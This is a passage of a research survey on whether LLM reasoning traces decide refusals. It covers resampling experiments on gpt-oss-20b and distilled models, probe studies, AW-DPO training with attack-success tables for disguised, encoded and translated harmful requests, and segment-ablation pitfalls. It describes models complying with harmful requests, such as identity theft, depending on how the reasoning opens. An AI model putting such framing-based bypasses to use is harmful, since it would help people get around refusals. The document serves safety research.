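Whether a model refuses usually depends more on the request than on the reasoning trace. The average score for gpt-oss-20b was 0.228, so the standard deviation over all its responses could be as high as 0.42, but the standard deviation over responses to a single request averaged 0.045. This model therefore rarely refuses a request on one attempt and complies on the next. When its responses to a request do differ in this way, the reasoning almost completely determines whether it refuses or complies.

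### Where the decision forms

Yamaguchi and colleagues adapted a method from research on mathematical reasoning to find where in the reasoning the outcome becomes settled. They cut a trace after each sentence in turn, had the model write the rest of the reasoning and a response ten times from each cut, and scored the results. The average score at each cut estimates the expected harm at that point, which is the quantity in Young's theory. The spread of the ten scores measures how uncertain the outcome still is.

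They applied this to two models, using 32 requests for each, and chose requests where different traces led to different outcomes. In the distilled Llama model, the spread fell sharply near the beginning of the reasoning, often after one sentence. In gpt-oss-20b, it fell gradually over the whole trace.

Experiments that supplied the opening sentence of the reasoning confirmed that it made the difference between refusal and compliance. When the distilled Llama model's reasoning began by saying that "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft", the average score over 15 continuations was 0.00. When it began "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft", the average was 0.98. The same two sentences gave 0.13 and 1.00 in the Qwen model distilled from the same teacher. Openings that describe a user's request generally led to refusals, and those that start on the task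 in the first person led more often to compliance. There were exceptions, such as an opening about figuring out "how to educate someone" about identity theft, which scored only 0.18.

The pattern resembles shallow safety alignment, except that the words that decide the outcome come at the start of the reasoning instead of the answer. If the model wrote these two openings equally often, expected harm would be 0.49 before the first sentence and either 0.00 or 0.98 after it. A penalty on harmful answers would then strongly train the model to describe the request as someone else's, even if the judge never read the reasoning.

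That push is hypothetical for the distilled models. They learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's output, without reinforcement learning, so they may have copied the link between opening and outcome from it. gpt-oss-20b was trained with reinforcement learning and a judge given OpenAI's safety policy, which could explain why its decisions form more gradually. But it is also more than twice as large as the distilled models, and Yamaguchi and colleagues say they can't separate the two causes.

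### How often does the reasoning change the outcome?

On a broader set of requests, the reasoning seems to matter much less. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning on thousands of harmful and harmless prompts. They trained a linear classifier, or probe, to predict from the model's internal state at the first token of the reasoning whether it would refuse. Given one prompt the model refused and one it complied with, the probe rated the refused prompt as more likely to be refused 84% to 95% of the time. A classifier given only the text of that token did little better than chance.

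The probe shows that the model's state reflects which prompts it tends to refuse. It can't show that the rest of the reasoning is irrelevant, because the state at the first token depends only on the prompt and that token. If two traces for the same prompt both begin with "Okay", the probe gives the same prediction for both, even when one ends in a refusal and the other in compliance.

Ri and colleagues therefore also cut traces at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of their length and sampled eight final responses from each cut. With $q$ as the share of refusals among the eight, they averaged $4q(1-q)$, which is 0 when all the responses agree and 1 when they split evenly. The average was already below 0.2 at the 20% cut. It would be about 0.2 if each cut had one outcome that occurred about 95% of the time, or if refusal had even odds at roughly a fifth of the cuts and the outcome was settled at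 the rest.

This places the decision early, but not necessarily before the reasoning, because the first fifth of a trace includes the opening sentences that proved decisive in the distilled Llama model. Agreement at one cut also doesn't rule out a later reversal, since all eight responses could refuse after a fifth of the reasoning and comply after all of it.

Ri and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each prompt with reasoning and 32 without, and recorded the majority outcome of each set. The outcome was the same with and without reasoning for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. Where reasoning changed the outcome, three models complied more often with both harmful and harmless requests, and gpt-oss-20b refused both more often. No model became better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

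Even reasoning that appears to weigh a request often doesn't change whether the model refuses. Ri and colleagues had three other models mark each sentence as leaning towards refusal, towards compliance or neither, then located the points where the lean reversed. In about 74% of these reversals, at least 95% of the responses sampled just before the change already had the same outcome. Preferences from a judge who reads only the answer have almost no systematic effect on such passages, so training could leave them intact or let them drift without affecting whether the model refuses.

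The two studies are compatible because Yamaguchi and colleagues located decisions on requests where they already knew the reasoning mattered, while Ri and colleagues averaged over all kinds of requests. Both also tested finished models, which may understate the pressure on the reasoning during training. A model that now always refuses a request may once have refused it only sometimes, and training would then have favoured whatever reasoning led to refusals.

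### Does recognising harm amount to refusing?

In *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) use a different kind of experiment to argue that refusals don't rely on reasoning at all. They took chat models that answer without a reasoning trace, such as Llama-2-7B-Chat, and trained a separate probe on each attention head, one of the parallel units in a transformer layer that gather information from earlier tokens. One set of probes distinguished harmful questions from ordinary ones, and the other right from wrong answers to common-sense questions.

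The probes for harm were almost perfectly accurate in every layer. The probes for common sense stayed near 50% in the first 11 layers and rose above 60% only in later layers. Hu and colleagues then disabled the 10% of heads in those first 11 layers that were most accurate on common sense. The common-sense probes fell to about 50% in every layer, while the harm probes stayed close to 100%.

The harm probes measure whether the model represents harmful and ordinary questions differently. Such a difference doesn't show that refusals are independent of the written reasoning, because a model can represent a question as harmful and still answer it. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) reports a small set of examples from a medical model. A readout of the model's internal "thoughts" while it read each request showed safety concerns for 11 of 14 requests that it refused and for none of 20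 harmless ones. The same concerns appeared for six harmful requests that it then answered.

Hu and colleagues also ran a behavioural test that comes closer to their claim. They had the models answer the questions before and after disabling the heads, and used a safety classifier to judge the replies to the harmful questions.

| Model | Common-sense accuracy, before → after | Safe replies, before → after |
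|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41.4% → 23.8% | 100.0% → 99.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 48.7% → 33.4% | 99.6% → 100.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 51.3% → 32.8% | 97.0% → 98.2% |

These models could lose much of their common sense and still give safe replies to openly harmful requests. But a damaged model might produce harmless nonsense, which the classifier would count as safe. Disguised requests, where the model has to work out what the user wants, would be a harder test. The models wrote no reasoning, so the result concerns their internal processing and doesn't show what written reasoning contributes.

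### Separate losses for the reasoning and the answer

Hu and colleagues then trained models that do write a reasoning trace. They fine-tuned base models on 4,000 safety examples and 16,000 general ones, with explanations by GPT-4o inserted before the answers. In about 15% of the outputs that still contained harmful content, the reasoning didn't match the answer. Either sound reasoning preceded an unsafe answer, or faulty reasoning preceded a safe one.

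A mismatch of the first type suggests that the reasoning failed to control the answer. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) describes what may be the same failure inside reasoning models with poor safety scores. A probe for refusal gave high readings through most of the reasoning, but the readings dropped abruptly at the last few tokens. Models with better safety training showed little or no drop. The other 85% of the failures Hu and colleagues found don't prove that the reasoning controls the answer, because a well-disguised request could mislead the model independently in the reasoning and in the answer.

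Ordinary DPO applies one preference to both parts, so it can reward faulty reasoning because the answer was safe. Hu and colleagues' method, AW-DPO, splits each response where the reasoning ends. They sampled five responses to each harmful prompt and had GPT-4o score the harmfulness of the reasoning, the answer and the whole. They paired responses whose overall scores differed by more than 0.5. The loss is

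$$\mathcal{L} = w_{\mathrm{rs}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}^{\mathrm{rs}} + w_{\mathrm{ans}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}^{\mathrm{ans}}, \qquad w_{\mathrm{rs}} = \frac{d_{\mathrm{rs}}}{d_{\mathrm{rs}} + d_{\mathrm{ans}}}, \qquad w_{\mathrm{ans}} = \frac{d_{\mathrm{ans}}}{d_{\mathrm{rs}} + d_{\mathrm{ans}}}$$

Each DPO term includes only the log-ratios of tokens in its own part, either the reasoning or the answer, and $d$ is the chosen response's harm score for that part minus the rejected response's. If $d$ is −0.2 for the reasoning and −0.8 for the answer, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8.

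Using separate losses for the reasoning and the answer also differs from weighting tokens within one loss. In ordinary DPO, the factor $\sigma(-m)$ depends on the total margin, so once the answer's margin is large, training nearly stops changing the reasoning too. If the answer has a margin of 4 and the reasoning a margin of 0, the shared factor is 0.018 for every token. With separate losses weighted 0.5 each, the factor is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the reasoning, about 14 times as large, and 0.009 for the answer.

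The weights can cause problems in the mismatched cases that motivated the method. For example, if the chosen response has the safer answer but the more harmful reasoning, the differences might be −0.8 and +0.2. The formula then gives the answer a weight of 1.33 and the reasoning a weight of −0.33. The negative weight correctly makes training favour the rejected response's reasoning, but a DPO loss with a negative weight has no lower bound. The weights also become very large when the two differences nearly cancel. Hu and colleagues multiplied both weights by 0.2, which they say helped to stabilise training.

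They tested the models on a set of harmful requests in plain form and in 20 disguised or translated forms. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against Llama-2-7B.

| Requests | DPO | AW-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 6.59% | 8.41% |
| Changed writing style | 5.80% | 4.74% |
| Persuasion | 1.45% | 2.82% |
| Encoding and encryption | 2.67% | 0.00% |
| Other languages | 26.41% | 4.14% |
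| Average of the 21 versions | 9.11% | 3.41% |

The average falls by almost two thirds, but requests in other languages account for about 93% of the improvement. Without them, the averages would be 3.7% and 3.2%. AW-DPO did worse than DPO on plain requests and on persuasion.

AW-DPO and the DPO baseline also differ in more than their loss. According to Hu and colleagues, the DPO baseline started from a model trained on refusals without reasoning and used a different preference dataset. AW-DPO started from the model trained with written explanations, against which attacks already succeeded only 7.57% of the time. Most of AW-DPO's advantage over the DPO baseline could therefore come from its better starting point or from the data.

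A fairer comparison used the same preference data for both losses on Llama-3.1-8B. Average attack success was 1.83% with DPO and 0.81% with AW-DPO. Attack success on plain requests was 1.82% for both, and about four fifths of the improvement came from encoded requests. Separate losses may help a little, but the result doesn't show that they do so by repairing mismatches. Counting mismatches before and after training would test that directly.

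The reasoning scores are also the least reliable part of the method. When Hu and colleagues reworded the instructions to GPT-4o, its new scores for answers correlated with the old ones at 0.91, but its scores for reasoning correlated at only 0.58. Some of the difference in weight between reasoning and answers must therefore be noise.

Another test added a marker to the prompt that was meant to make the trained Llama-3.2-3B model skip its reasoning. Attack success rose only from 0.58% to 0.76%. If the model did skip its reasoning, it hardly needed that reasoning to refuse when it answered. The reasoning could still have helped during training. Attack success against Llama-2-7B was 25.99% after fine-tuning on refusals alone and 7.57% after fine-tuning on the same refusals with explanations.

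### Mistaking the place of the answer for an important step

A common way to test whether a model's answer to a math problem depends on the reasoning before it is to corrupt part of a solution, give it to the model and see whether accuracy drops. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) shows that this test, called segment ablation, can mislead when the solution ends with a line such as "The answer is 12", because corrupting the last third then changes the stated answer as well as the working.

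Garcia found that corrupting the last third of solutions to school mathematics problems lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy by 76 percentage points, while corrupting the first or middle third had no such effect. When Garcia removed only the line with the answer and left the working intact, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by four points. This suggests that most of the original drop came from corrupting the stated answer rather than the late reasoning steps.

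In another experiment, Garcia varied the working and the stated answer separately. The table shows the share of problems each model answered correctly.

| Working | Stated answer | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100% | 100% |
| Corrupted | Correct | 95% | 98.7% |
| Correct | Wrong | 40% | 35.3% |
| Corrupted | Wrong | 2% | 4.7% |

Both models mostly repeated the stated answer, though correct working made them somewhat less likely to repeat a wrong one. The answer's position also mattered. Qwen2.5-7B followed a wrong answer 59% of the time when it was the last step, but only 2% when Garcia moved it to a header before the question. Larger models repeated the stated answer less often. Qwen2.5-32B answered 94% of problems correctly even when correct working was followed by a wrong last line.

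Models can still depend on their working when they solve a problem themselves. Garcia interrupted Qwen2.5-3B after each step of its own solutions and asked for the answer. Accuracy was 2% after one step, 14% after two and 27% after three, compared with 56% for complete solutions. Of the problems it eventually got right, it could answer fewer than 4% correctly after the first step. In this case the answer forms over the course of the reasoning, which is necessary for training on correct answers to improve the steps.

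The same confusion could arise with refusals. In a trace in Yamaguchi and colleagues' paper, gpt-oss-20b ends by stating that the request is disallowed and that it must refuse. Deleting or reversing such a line might well change the response, making it look as if the model decided there. Yamaguchi and colleagues' method is less prone to this error because the model rewrites everything after the cut. If earlier sentences have already determined the outcome, the model will usually reach the same conclusion again, and the spread will already be low before the closing line.

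### Masking parts of a response in supervised fine-tuning

Some recent experiments leave either the reasoning or the answer out of the training loss. They show how training on one part can affect the other, but they use supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show what preference training would do.

Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, fine-tuned four reasoning models on chemistry questions whose answers included an explanation but no separate reasoning trace. Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B stopped writing usable traces on chemistry, though their accuracy there rose to between 50% and 57%. On school mathematics, Qwen3-8B wrote a complete trace only 60% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 80% overall but was 98% when it wrote a complete trace, so the drop came mostly from missing or incomplete traces rather than a lost ability to reason.

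A few tokens caused much of this. In one format, the training text contained an empty reasoning block, and the loss trained the model to close the block as soon as it opened it. When Twist and colleagues kept the empty block in the text but left it out of the loss, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B kept much more of their reasoning. This masking didn't fully protect every model. A distilled Llama model wrote complete traces for 54% of chemistry questions when only the answer counted in the loss, and Olmo-3-7B often failed to finish its traces under every method they tried.

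Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026), in *Post-Reasoning*, masked the answer instead, computing the loss only on the justification that followed it. The answers still improved in 91% of the combinations of model and benchmark. The models answered before writing any justification, so the training must have changed the answers through shared parameters. Part of the gain came from the prompt, since asking untrained models to answer and then justify also improved most results. The tuned models did better than untrained models given that prompt in 73% of cases.

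Hu and colleagues' loss would allow an equivalent test with preferences. A researcher could train on the answers alone by setting the weight on the reasoning to zero, then resample the reasoning sentence by sentence to see whether the model still makes its decisions in the same places.
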